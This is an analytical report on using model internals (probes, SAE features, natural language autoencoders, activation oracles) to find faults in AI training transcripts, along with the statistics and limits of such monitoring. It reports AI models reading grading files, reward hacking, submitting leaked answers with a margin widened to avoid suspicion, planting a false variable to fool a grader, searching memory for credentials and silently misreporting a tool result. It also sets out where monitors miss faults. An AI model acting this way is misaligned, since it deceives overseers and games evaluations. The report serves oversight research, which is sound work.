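
In one of the published episodes, the model searched the file system for anything related to the scoring of its task and found files that specified the grading criteria. The scan flagged the transcript because a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" was active during the search. In another, the model had to complete a task in a web browser and concluded that its tools were not sufficient, so it found and used a different program on the computer that let it run system commands. Features labelled "snooping and stealthy investigation" and "security bypass" were active while it considered and carried out this plan. The remaining episode is the one in which a bug had removed the file-deletion tool and the model emptied the files.

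An overseer would want to know about episodes like these. A model that has read the grading criteria can earn reward without doing the task properly, and a model that learns to work around the limits of its tools may also do so where the limits exist for safety. But the two new episodes, like the emptied files, left plain evidence in the model's commands, so a monitor that read only the transcript might have caught them too. The episodes show that features can pick troubling transcripts out of a large collection, but not that features were necessary to find them.

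Anthropic had never run the method at this scale, and it does not expect most of the issues to be unique to Mythos Preview. If that is right, earlier models may have trained on similar episodes without anyone noticing.

The company sometimes fixed problems that the scan revealed, but it says it never used feature values as a direct training signal. For example, it did not lower the reward whenever a deception feature was active, since that could teach a model to deceive without activating the feature. Repairing a faulty task carries less of this risk because it removes an opportunity to cheat and doesn't reward the model for its activations.

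### Mythos 5 and the models after it

Two months later, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners and the same model, with more safeguards, to the public as Claude Fable 5. According to their *System Card* (2026), Anthropic now used probes trained for chosen areas of concern, including dishonesty, reward hacking, emotions and evaluation awareness, and ran them on every transcript for most of post-training. A Claude-based pipeline again clustered and filtered the top-scoring transcripts, and people reviewed the most worrying ones.

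Probes use little enough compute to scan every transcript. A linear probe adds one dot product per token. In the largest K2-Horizon model, whose activation vectors have 6,144 entries, that means 6,144 multiplications, compared with the billions needed to compute the activation itself. Having a second language model read every transcript would take far more compute than running a probe.

Full coverage matters most for rare faults. Suppose that a fault occurs in 10 transcripts out of a million and engineers sample 2 per cent of them. The chance that the sample contains no faulty transcripts is about 82 per cent. If the fault occurs in 100 transcripts, that chance falls to about 13 per cent. A probe that runs on every transcript will process all the faulty ones, though it may not detect the fault. These numbers are invented, and Anthropic does not give the sampling rate for Mythos Preview.

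The examples from Mythos 5 also show that a probe's name may only loosely describe what it finds. A probe for "feeling bored" flagged a case of reward hacking, which Anthropic calls unexpected. A probe for "instruction violation" flagged a literature search in which the user had asked for every connection. The model made one tool call, said that no relevant papers existed and stopped with 2.43 million tokens of its budget left. A probe for "feeling anxious" flagged a conversation in which a furious writer berated the model over drafting errors. Only the instruction-violation probe found roughly what its name suggests, and the other two were useful because someone read what they had flagged.

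Anthropic also gave an automated investigator a way to translate activations into text, and ran it on the flagged transcripts. It used an investigator for later models too, but on transcripts that behavioural monitoring had flagged, mostly from early snapshots. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, both describe this approach. Neither card's account of white-box work describes a scan with probes.

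| Model | What selected transcripts for study of internals | Reported coverage of reinforcement-learning transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | SAE features | Periodic samples, scanned with features |
| Mythos 5 (June) | Probes, along with other sources | Every transcript for most of post-training, scanned with probes |
| Opus 5 (July) | Behavioural monitoring | 15 per cent, screened automatically |
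| Mythos 5.1 (September) | Behavioural monitoring | Samples at every training step, read by a model looking for cheating |

Anthropic may well have kept using the probes and left them out of the system cards. But the published role of internals changed from helping to find suspicious transcripts, in the first two models, to helping to interpret transcripts that other methods had already found, in the next two. Anthropic released the next models in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The contents of *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a long review of their system card by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), list a section on white-box analysis.

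Meanwhile, text-based methods had reached a similar scale. For Opus 5, Anthropic used a language model to summarise about 1.5 million episodes from the final phase of training. Claude models then read about 400 transcripts in full, and a person checked the notable claims. Without using activations, this review found two honesty problems. The model often gave a confident final answer that its reasoning did not support, and in rarer cases it settled on one answer in its reasoning and then submitted another. For example, when asked how likely some code was to compile, it repeatedly arrived at 0.85 and then answered 0.82.

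The clearest case of a discovery leading to a fix also came from manual review, which showed early in the training of Mythos 5.1 that some computer-use tasks were rewarding the model for guessing login details. Anthropic then audited all its computer-use environments and temporarily removed about half of them from future runs.

### Catching reward hacks from activations

The published cases suggest that activations do respond to reward hacking, but they leave open how much an overseer gains.

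In the case that the "feeling bored" probe flagged, Mythos 5 was working in a code repository whose history contained the finished solution. In its written reasoning, the model acknowledged that the task was graded, noted the solution and decided to match it, with the excuse that this was good engineering. Its final report mentioned neither the solution nor the history. The report alone would have misled a reader, but a monitor that could read the reasoning had enough information to detect the problem.

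Engineers may also disagree about what counts as a hack. In this case, the task did not forbid looking at the history. A strict reviewer would still call it cheating, but a lenient one might call it resourceful, so any detector's measured accuracy would depend on the reviewer. Anthropic reports the same difficulty with classifiers that read text, particularly in computer-use tasks, where there are many ways to reach a goal and it is often unclear which are legitimate.

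An episode from internal use of Mythos Preview, not from training, shows the timing more clearly. The model had been told not to read database records that contained the answer to its task. While working on another problem, it wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. According to Anthropic, no worrying features were active when the model wrote the search, which suggests the leak was accidental. Once the answer appeared, features associated with cheating and possessing privileged information became strongly active. The model submitted the leaked number and widened the stated margin of error so that the result would not look suspicious.

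The comparison is useful because both measurements come from the same task and conversation, so a difference in topic or writing style between two sets of transcripts cannot explain the result. But after the search, the model's context also contained a leaked answer and the model's own remarks about having seen it, and a feature that merely tracks such remarks would also have become active. The model also wrote that its margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight", which would be clear evidence to a monitor that reads its reasoning.

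Activations also cannot show whether a hack earned reward, because that depends on the grader. Attempted hacks are far more common than rewarded ones. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.8 read samples of episodes and judge whether the model tried to obtain answers from outside the task and whether this earned it reward. In the environments that recent models share, every model attempted this in roughly 20 to 28 per cent of episodes. On a large family of coding tasks, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about 0.06 per cent, compared with 0.12 to 0.44 per cent for earlier models.

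An overseer would benefit from sorting flagged transcripts by reward as well as by probe score, because training reinforces only the hacks that earn reward. The training program already stores the reward for each attempt, so this takes almost no extra work.

### A rare fault in a million transcripts

Rare faults cause a problem for any alarm, however good its detector. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a scan flags 1 per cent of one million transcripts, and that it catches 80 of the 100 transcripts that contain a serious fault. A filtering model then keeps 90 per cent of the real faults among the flagged transcripts and discards 95 per cent of the false alarms.

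| Stage | With the fault | Without the fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All transcripts | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged by the scan | 80 | 9,920 | 10,000 |
| Left after filtering | 72 | 496 | 568 |

Precision is the share of flagged transcripts that contain a real fault. The scan caught four faults in five, but its precision was only 80 out of 10,000, or 0.8 per cent. Filtering raised that to 72 out of 568, or about one in eight. At ten minutes per transcript, reading everything the scan flagged would take almost 1,700 hours, and reading what remained after filtering would take about 95. The filter makes the scan practical, but it discards eight real faults, on top of the 20 that the scan missed.

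The general relation is

precision = recall × prevalence / flag rate

where recall is the share of faults that the scan catches and prevalence is the share of transcripts that contain one. Recall cannot exceed 1, so precision cannot exceed prevalence divided by flag rate. With Mythos 5.1's rate of rewarded cheating, 0.06 per cent, a scan that flags 1 per cent of transcripts could reach a precision of 6 per cent at most, even with a perfect detector.

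For common faults, the same threshold instead misses most cases. If 20 per cent of a million transcripts contain an attempt to cheat, a scan that flags 10,000 transcripts can catch at most 5 per cent of the 200,000 cases, even if every flag is correct. An engineer can still discover the problem from these flags and repair a faulty task without seeing every case, but the flags are not enough to measure how widespread the problem is.

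The actual flag rate may also drift from 1 per cent. Anthropic set its threshold on the calibration set, so the rate holds only while training transcripts resemble that set. Using several features raises the rate. If 20 unrelated features each flagged 1 per cent of transcripts, together they would flag about 18 per cent. Longer transcripts also raise it, because they contain more tokens that could cross the threshold. If each token had a one-in-a-million chance of crossing by accident, a transcript of 5,000 tokens would trigger a false alarm 0.5 per cent of the time, and one of 50,000 tokens almost 5 per cent of the time.

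In its study of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that episode lengths shifted during reinforcement learning, so it had to separate long episodes from short ones before comparing rates over time. Without a similar correction, the number of deception flags might rise only because the model had started to write more.

### Missing numbers

Anthropic's accounts of the two scans leave out most of what one would need to judge them:

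- how many transcripts the scan flagged, and how many features or probes it used
- what share of the flagged transcripts contained a real fault
- how many faults the scan missed
- whether a monitor that reads text had already flagged the same transcripts
- which tasks engineers repaired as a result, and whether the behaviour then became rarer

Some of these numbers would be easy to collect. Reviewers could estimate precision by reading 200 randomly chosen transcripts from the filtered set. If the true precision were one in eight, their estimate would usually fall within about 5 percentage points of it. Anthropic publishes rates from classifiers that read text. For example, it reported that Mythos 5.1 gave a false account of its own work in 0.18 per cent of episodes on a shared set of environments. Similar figures for probes would let outsiders compare the two approaches.

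Misses are much harder to count. If reviewers read 1,000 unflagged transcripts and found no faults, they could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the fault rate was below about 0.3 per cent. At that rate, 990,000 unflagged transcripts could contain nearly 3,000 faults. Reviewers would have to read about 150,000 transcripts without finding a fault to show that there were no more than 20, as in the invented example.

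A developer with two detectors can estimate the total number of faults in the way ecologists estimate animal populations. Suppose that probes find 80 faults, a text monitor finds 60, and 48 appear on both lists. The probes have then caught 48 of the monitor's 60, or 80 per cent. If they do equally well on faults that the monitor missed, their 80 finds are 80 per cent of the total, which must be about 100. This assumption is optimistic because both detectors probably find blatant faults and miss subtle ones, in which case the true total is higher. The comparison also shows how many faults only the probes found, in this case 32, which is the number most relevant to whether internal inspection improves oversight.

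### Probes that go out of date

A probe is a fixed direction, but training changes the model at every step. Engineers who fit a probe at one checkpoint and use it for the rest of the run assume that the model will keep representing the concept in the same way.

The toy probe for test recognition shows two ways this can fail. Its direction was *w* = (3, 0, −1) and its threshold was 6. The average activation was (4, 1, 1) on the test prompts, which scores 11, and (1, 1, 2) on the matching prompts, which scores 1.

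Suppose further training raises the first entry by 2 on all text. The averages become (6, 1, 1) and (3, 1, 2), with scores of 17 and 7. Both scores are now above the threshold, so the probe flags ordinary text. The direction still separates the two sets perfectly, and engineers can fix the probe by moving the threshold to 12.

Suppose instead that training moves the concept to another part of the vector, so that the test prompts average (1, 4, 2) and the others stay at (1, 1, 2). Both averages now score 1, so no threshold can separate them. Engineers have to run the original prompts through the new checkpoint and subtract the means again, which gives *w* = (0, 3, 0) and scores of 12 and 3.

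A blind probe is more dangerous than one that raises many false flags, because people notice false flags but can take an absence of flags as good news. A cautious team would hold out a set of labelled examples, score them with the probe at every saved checkpoint, and refit the probe when its accuracy falls. This is easy when the examples are fixed prompts, but harder when the probe should detect the model's own misconduct, because the team then needs fresh examples from the current model, and the misconduct may have changed form. Anthropic trained its SAE for Mythos Preview on one snapshot, and its accounts of the two scans do not mention refitting.

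Post-training changed the model's behaviour. Anthropic collected transcripts in which Mythos Preview had misbehaved, cut each off just before the bad action, and had both the pretrained model and the final model continue from there. The final model cheated on tasks and acted overeagerly more often than the pretrained model, but it was somewhat less likely to deceive or take destructive actions.

The company had trouble finding the internal source of these changes. It measured the causal effects of individual features by steering, and these effects often changed during post-training. It also found no clear relation between a feature's effect on behaviour and the change in how active the feature was. A feature might therefore become more active without making the related behaviour more likely.

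This finding does not prove that the scan had gone out of date, because a feature could still mark the right concept after the model began to respond to that concept differently. Such a feature may be good enough for a scan that only selects transcripts, but the changed response is a serious problem for anyone using the feature's average value to gauge how risky the model is becoming.

### When a high score marks restraint

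Even at a single checkpoint, a feature can be strongly active without pushing the model towards the action its label describes. In one session, Mythos Preview lacked the credentials it needed to finish a coding job and searched the memory of a running program for them. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active at several points. Anthropic replayed the session with that feature steered up or down, and both reduced the search for credentials.

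When the feature was suppressed, the model never considered searching memory and carried on with the task by ordinary means. When it was moderately amplified, the model stopped, called the task unsafe and refused. In some other settings, moderate amplification made the bad action more likely and stronger amplification led to refusal. Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the idea of the action and its badness, so a weak signal makes the model consider the action, while a strong one also triggers caution.

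If the same holds without steering, a scan that flags the highest activations could pick out some transcripts in which the model recognised a danger and held back, and miss real misconduct in a transcript with a middling score. The experiment does not settle how common this is in ordinary use, because steering adds a vector at every token. A developer could check by comparing the rate of misconduct among transcripts with high, middling and low scores.

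Emotions can also mislead an overseer who watches only for distress, one of the concepts on the scan's list. In a study of destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission, Anthropic found that vectors for positive emotions were more active just before the action and vectors for negative emotions were less active. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions, and steering towards frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect.

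A second internal method can help clarify what a feature means, but the methods sometimes give different results. In another session, a safety classifier blocked Mythos Preview from adding a dangerous permission setting to a script. The model then wrote a version that left the setting for the user to add, while features for policy violation and secrecy were active. A tool that translates activations into text suggested that the model regarded this workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features reflected the model getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. The company also built a probe for evaluation awareness and found it "somewhat noisy" and only weakly correlated with the translation tool's results.

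### Finding meaning in random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it what the people were feeling. The scan appeared to show brain activity. The researchers had deliberately tested thousands of small regions without correcting for the number of tests, to show how easily this method could mislead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar problem with neural networks. Probes, SAEs, attribution methods and even some causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

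A linear classifier can fit meaningless labels because activations have so many entries. With 6,144 entries per vector, it can almost always fit any labelling of up to 6,144 examples. If engineers labelled 3,000 transcripts as honest or deceptive by tossing a coin, the classifier could still sort them perfectly. It would do no better than chance on new transcripts, so testing it on fresh examples exposes the error.

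Searching through many features creates a similar risk. Suppose an SAE has 100,000 features, and engineers look for those that are more active on the deceptive text in each of ten contrasting pairs. If every feature were equally likely to be more active on either text in a pair, about 98 would pass all ten comparisons by luck. With 20 pairs, the expected number falls to about 0.1. Anthropic does not report how many pairs it used for each concept.

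The hardest problem, which more pairs do not solve, is that even a network with random weights carries information about its input. Each word enters the network as its own vector, and some trace of that vector survives in later layers whatever the weights are. A probe on a random network can therefore learn to recognise transcripts that contain the word "grader", including new ones. Likewise, an SAE feature that responds to a single word will have top examples that look coherent, and a person can easily label it.

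Engineers can test for this by fitting the same probe to a copy of the network with random weights, or by training a simple classifier on the words alone. If either does as well as the original probe, the probe's success isn't evidence of what the model has computed.

This matters less when engineers use a feature only to find transcripts, because they then judge each transcript by what the model did. A feature that tracks the word "grader" can still lead them to transcripts worth reading. The risk is greater when the feature itself is the evidence. Anthropic's concern about the emptied files, for example, rested partly on an active guilt feature. A suitable control would be matching transcripts in which the user asks the model to empty the files. If the feature were just as active there, it would be responding to overwriting files, and the claim about guilt would fail.

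## Translating activations into text to find the cause of a fault

A feature label such as "strategic manipulation" can lead engineers to a suspicious transcript, but it gives them little idea of why the model acted that way. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic published in May 2026, turn each activation into several sentences of English. Anthropic's researchers have used this text to look for the causes of faults they had already noticed in a model's output.

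### From activation to text and back

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how to build an NLA, starting with two copies of the model being studied. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word and writes an explanation of the activation. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the explanation and tries to reproduce the activation.

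The reconstruction loss is the average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², the squared distance between the original activation *h* and the reconstruction *ĥ*. To make this easier to interpret, the researchers report the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

where *h̄* is the mean activation. Suppose there are only two activations, (3, 1) and (1, 3). Their mean is (2, 2), and each is at a squared distance of 2 from it. A reconstructor that always guesses the mean has an FVE of 0. One that produces (2.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 2.5) has a squared error of 0.5 each time, so its FVE is 1 − 0.5/2, or 0.75.

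The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to predict the original activation from the explanation. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning instead, because it chooses words one at a time and training can't pass the error back through those choices. For the open models in the study, the verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, and training makes the ones that lead to better reconstructions more likely.

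Plain copies of the model wrote nonsense because they had never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise many text snippets, and trained both copies on those summaries and the matching activations. This gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty kept the verbalizer close to its initial writing style so people could still read its output.

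Each of the main Claude NLAs reads a single layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that NLAs lose little FVE on lightly fine-tuned descendants of the original model. Engineers may therefore be able to use one NLA for several checkpoints, although a long post-training run can change a model more than light fine-tuning does.

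### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false explanation

The loss only compares the original activation with its reconstruction. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "the user is Norwegian" whenever an activation encoded a Russian user, and the reconstructor learned to turn that phrase back into the Russian activation. The reconstruction would be excellent even though the explanation was false. Šekrst and Geld (2026) make this their central objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. A successful reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information to identify an activation, but not that the text correctly describes what the activation does.

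Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the objective requires the text to be readable or to match the activation in meaning. In early runs without the summaries, the text sometimes became garbled while FVE kept rising. To look for hidden codes in the finished NLAs, they paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their order and translated them into French. FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor probably doesn't depend on hidden patterns in the wording. But this test would not expose the false "Norwegian", because the word keeps its meaning in French. A reconstructor trained separately from the verbalizer might expose it, because it would not have learned the word's private meaning. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) defines a score from such an independent reconstructor, to be used with the usual score.

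The initial summaries create another risk. The researchers prompted Opus 4.5 to read a text and describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of it. The verbalizer therefore started by imitating plausible guesses from a model that had seen the text but not the activations. The researchers acknowledge that this adds unknown biases.

An NLA's text can become less useful even as its reconstruction improves. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-weight model, and scored them throughout training. Every score rose over the first 100 of 500 reinforcement-learning steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the NLAs got worse at revealing when a book was written and at naming a plausible method behind a mathematical answer. A developer who trains an NLA until its FVE stops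 rising may therefore get a worse tool for investigating faults.

### Replies in the wrong language

Early checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language to prompts written entirely in English. In one example, a distressed user wrote at three in the morning that they were drinking vodka while their mother slept in the next room, and the model answered in Russian. It still answered in Russian when researchers changed the drink to champagne, so the mention of vodka was not needed to trigger the Russian reply.

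The explanations suggested that the model had inferred a Russian speaker before it reached the word "vodka". Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reports that the explanation at the word "next" already referred to Russian. At "sitting", it described broken English that was probably a translation from Russian. An SAE feature for Russia also became active at "next". (The system card calls the verbalizer an "activation oracle", a name that now usually refers to a different tool.)

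Researchers then searched the explanations for language names in five transcripts where the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. The name of the eventual reply's language appeared persistently, long before the model wrote in it. Mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero, which rules out a general tendency of the verbalizer to mention foreign languages.

This fixation on the user's supposed native language led the researchers to suspect that some fine-tuning examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response still in the original language. Training on such pairs could teach a model to look for traces of another language in English prompts, because those traces predict the language of the response. The researchers later found such pairs in the training data.

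The system card's account doesn't mention the faulty data, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported three months later. Both accounts concern early checkpoints, not the released model. Neither reports whether engineers removed the bad examples and, if so, whether the switching stopped, which would have been the best test of the explanation.

This was mainly a performance fault, since a reply that the user cannot read is useless. It could also have been a safety fault in the vodka example, where the user may have needed urgent help. Ordinary output revealed the problem, and the NLA helped only with finding the cause. A simpler search with a language-identification program might have found the same data by listing every fine-tuning example with an English prompt and a non-English response, although it would also have listed legitimate translation tasks. The NLA's explanations gave researchers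 a specific reason to look for translated prompts.

### The tool that returned 492

Automated behavioural tests showed that Opus 4.6 sometimes misreported what a tool had returned. In one test, a user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model told the user that the result was 491 and did not mention the conflict. Its instructions included a note that users could not see the tool's output, but also a requirement to report results accurately.

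SAE features related to deception were active, so researchers wanted to know whether the model had intended to mislead the user. They computed an attribution graph, a map of how strongly features influence each other and the final output. In the graph, a feature for "ends in 92", active on the tool's output, pushed the output towards 492. It competed with a feature for "ends in 91", active on the user's question, which pushed the output towards 491, the answer the model had worked out before it called the tool.

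The earlier calculation had the stronger influence, so the model could write 491 without planning to deceive. The NLA explanations also indicated that the model was relying on an answer it had already calculated, and they referred to deception only at the misreported number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model registered the discrepancy as it answered but had not planned to deceive. A check that used no internals also suggests that the model recognised the error. When researchers had it write the user's next message, it produced doubts such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?"

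The two accounts of this case present the evidence in different orders. The NLA paper begins with the NLA explanations, which suggest the mechanism, and then uses the attribution graph to confirm it. The system card begins with the features that led to the suspicion, then uses the graph to give an innocent explanation, and presents the verbalizer's output last. If the system card follows the order of the actual investigation, the case shows that the NLA and the attribution graph agree, but it is weaker evidence that an NLA can find the right hypothesis first.

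As in the Dallas example, the graph is a hypothesis until researchers test it on the model itself. Neither account of the tool case includes a test of this kind, such as suppressing "ends in 91" to see whether the model then outputs 492.

The fault affected both performance and safety. A silent correction hides a broken tool from the person who needs to repair it. It is also a false statement about evidence, and the same habit could hide a failed safety test. The internal evidence made the fault look less serious because it was evidence against planned deception. Anthropic still notes a theoretical risk that such behaviour could generalise to other kinds of deception. The system card's account does not mention a change to training.

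### Auditing a deliberately misaligned model

In both cases, the researchers did not know the full cause in advance, so they could not measure how often an NLA leads to the right one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose hidden motive they already knew. It tried to exploit flaws in reward models, which score answers during training, to get higher scores. The model was first trained on invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. It was then trained to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal the reason.

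An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the model. To succeed, the agent had to establish in its report that the model knew its odd habits were documented reward-model biases, not just list the habits. According to Anthropic's announcement of the method, agents with an NLA but no access to the training data succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts. Agents without an NLA succeeded in less than 3 per cent, even when they had other interpretability tools.

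In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA over the response, and found a reference to known reward-model biases. The NLA helped agents connect a habit to its cause, but it did not help them find significantly more habits.

A 13 per cent success rate is low for a single investigation. If attempts were independent, ten of them would include at least one success about 75 per cent of the time, but someone would still have to tell the correct reports from the wrong ones.

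How much the NLA helped also depended on what else the agent could search. Agents with access to the pretraining text quickly found the invented documents, and the NLA did not help them. Agents with access to the data from every stage did worse because they mostly searched the post-training data, and the NLA did help them.

The test was favourable to NLAs in some ways. The researchers built the NLA from the misaligned model, so its weights already encoded the invented study. They also placed it just before the middle layer, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. Text from NLAs placed two thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor who did not already know the answer would not have had that earlier work to help choose the layer.

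The invented documents may also have made the hidden motive easier to find. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues found that models were easier to audit when they had learned a behaviour from documents describing it than when they had learned it from demonstrations. For the models trained on demonstrations, tools that used internals made almost no difference on average. The misaligned Haiku model learned from both documents and demonstrations.

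Bazzani and Mossing tested more directly whether an NLA adds anything to simply asking a model questions. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge, for example, a writer's native language or age group, using 32 wordings of each question. For almost every wording, the model answered more accurately from NLA explanations of its own activations than from the text itself. But Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B was with either source. A stronger model that reads the transcript may therefore make the NLA unnecessary, at least for facts that the text reveals.

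### Invented details

NLAs often confabulate, presenting invented details as fact. When the verbalizer explained an activation from a two-line poem about a carrot, it quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which did not appear in the prompt. For a text about Korean historical records, it correctly identified the subject but named a source the text had not mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about themes were more reliable than claims about names or quotations, and that the rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training.

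They give several rules for reading the output:

- Look for themes, and do not rely on single details.
- Give more weight to a claim that recurs at several tokens.
- Check claims about the prompt against the prompt.
- Treat an explanation as a hypothesis, and test it with an independent method.

The rule about recurrence has some support. When the researchers compared explanations at the last ten tokens of a text, the claims that recurred were more likely to be true. But a verbalizer with a persistent bias would also repeat itself, so a control is still useful, such as the count of other foreign languages in the switching case. These checks also concern claims about the text, which anyone can verify. No comparable check exists for claims about what the model believed or intended, and those are usually the ones an auditor cares about. (Anthropic also uses NLAs to look for signs that a model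 suspects a test or is thinking about its grader.)

Steering can test whether an explanation describes something that affects behaviour. The poem's first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's explanation suggested that Opus 4.6 was planning to rhyme it with "rabbit". Researchers edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese". They used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors, then added the difference between them to the model's activation at the line break. When they steered strongly enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit" and usually wrote "mouse" or "house". However, they put the overall success rate at only about 50 per cent, and some of the altered lines were odd.

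Even successful steering can be interpreted in more than one way. In a similar experiment, researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in an explanation, and the model's choices changed accordingly. Šekrst and Geld argue that the added vector may act like a new instruction, so the result does not prove that the original activation contained a belief about rewards.

Training can reduce false claims, but when Bazzani and Mossing rewarded accuracy throughout training, the explanations became vague and hedged. Rewarding accuracy for only 50 steps at the end made the claims more accurate with a much smaller increase in vagueness.

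### The cost of reading a transcript

An NLA's verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript takes 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to do this for longer transcripts. The K2 Team's office-work specialist produced more than 55 million tokens per update, so explaining them all would take over 27 billion tokens each time. Anthropic therefore describes NLAs as impractical for large-scale monitoring during training. Before using an NLA, engineers need to select a transcript, and often a passage within it, with a method that uses less compute.

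Training also takes a lot of compute. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the reinforcement-learning stage took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs and raised FVE from 0.38 to 0.71.

Averaging neighbouring activations would leave less text to read. One explanation for every 64 tokens would produce a sixty-fourth as much text as one for every token. Bazzani and Mossing found that this works for some faults and not others. As they averaged over more tokens, a secret word that showed up mainly at one token became harder to recover, but signs that the model had fabricated a result became easier to detect until the average included tokens outside the fabricated passage.

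### Asking an activation a question

An activation oracle also turns activations into text, but it answers a specific question about them, such as "Is the model hiding something?" In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on about a million examples with known answers, from tasks that included describing a model's hidden instructions, classifying text and predicting nearby words. Training an oracle for an 8-billion-weight model takes about 10 hours on one H100, which is much less computing than NLA training needs.

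Their oracle recovered a secret word in 21 per cent of attempts, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier tool that used internals. On two of three secret-keeping tasks, the oracle matched or beat the best methods that used only prompts. In AuditBench, activation oracles were one of the two strongest tools that used internals, and improved on ordinary chat for 8 of the 14 hidden behaviours.

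Asking an oracle a question makes its answer easier to use, but the question also gives it a hint it can guess from. If researchers had asked an oracle whether Opus 4.6 represented its user as Russian, it could have answered yes because the idea was plausible. An NLA gets no such hint, so a reference to Russian in its output is stronger evidence. The researchers would also have had to suspect the answer before asking.

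*Current activation oracles are hard to use*, an independent test by researchers in the MATS training programme, found that 49 per cent of an oracle's answers to 77 questions were vague or generic. The researchers also collected 54 neutral phrases that a model had written while solving problems, and compared the oracle's answers when the original problem was complete and when it lacked necessary information. The phrases were identical in both cases but the activations behind them differed. The oracle gave the same answer for 53 of the 54 phrases, probably because it relied mostly on the words. It did detect a weak steering vector before the model's writing visibly changed, so it was using some information from the activations.

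### Predicting what would change the behaviour

An explanation that identifies the cause of a behaviour should help people predict what would change that behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* tested this on faults that nobody had planted. In one, the open model Gemma 3 misread a function that produced random numbers in 26 of 30 responses. When an investigating agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, which suggests that the original names had misled the model.

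The researchers collected many such experiments, showed Claude Opus 4.8 each transcript with a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Claude's predictions were no better with access to an NLA, an activation oracle or an SAE than with the transcript alone. The NLA's explanations usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but for edits that did change the behaviour, only 0.6 per cent of them explicitly stated that one caused the other.

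These results come from models with 8 and 27 billion weights, and NLAs for larger models may do better. For now, direct experiments are a strong alternative, since a full investigation with prompt edits costs about one or two dollars. One such edit, replacing vodka with champagne, ruled out one cause of the Russian replies. But prompt edits can only show which parts of the prompt matter, and the suspected source of the language switching was in the training data.

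## Whether activations reveal what written reasoning leaves out

A chain-of-thought monitor can only detect what a model writes down. Internal tools would therefore be most useful when a model's activations encode a relevant belief or motive that its text never mentions. Anthropic has published several apparent examples of this, as well as a study that tracked one unwritten belief through training.

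### Visible acts and unwritten motives

During training, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a task. It used one anyway, and its script set a variable called "No_macro_used" to True. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the model wrote nothing about being graded. But explanations from a natural language autoencoder (NLA) referred to a presumed grader and described the variable as a way to mislead it. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* quotes some of the wording, including "possibly to cheat detection".

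The macro and the false variable were both visible, so a monitor that compared the script with the instructions could have flagged them. The explanations added a motive, which affects how an overseer should respond. A variable left over from an earlier draft needs only a correction, but an attempt to fool the grader suggests that training may be rewarding deception. The Decoder concludes that the model tried to deceive. The evidence for this motive is weaker than the evidence for the act, because NLAs sometimes invent details.

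The researchers also studied a simpler case with Claude Opus 4.6, in which a user asked for a random odd number but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Without the formula, the model always gave an odd number. With it, the model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the reward appeared in the NLA explanations. Removing the formula changed the answer, which was enough to show the formula's influence without an NLA. An overseer who can guess what is influencing a model can test that guess directly by editing the prompt, so an NLA is more useful when nobody has a guess.

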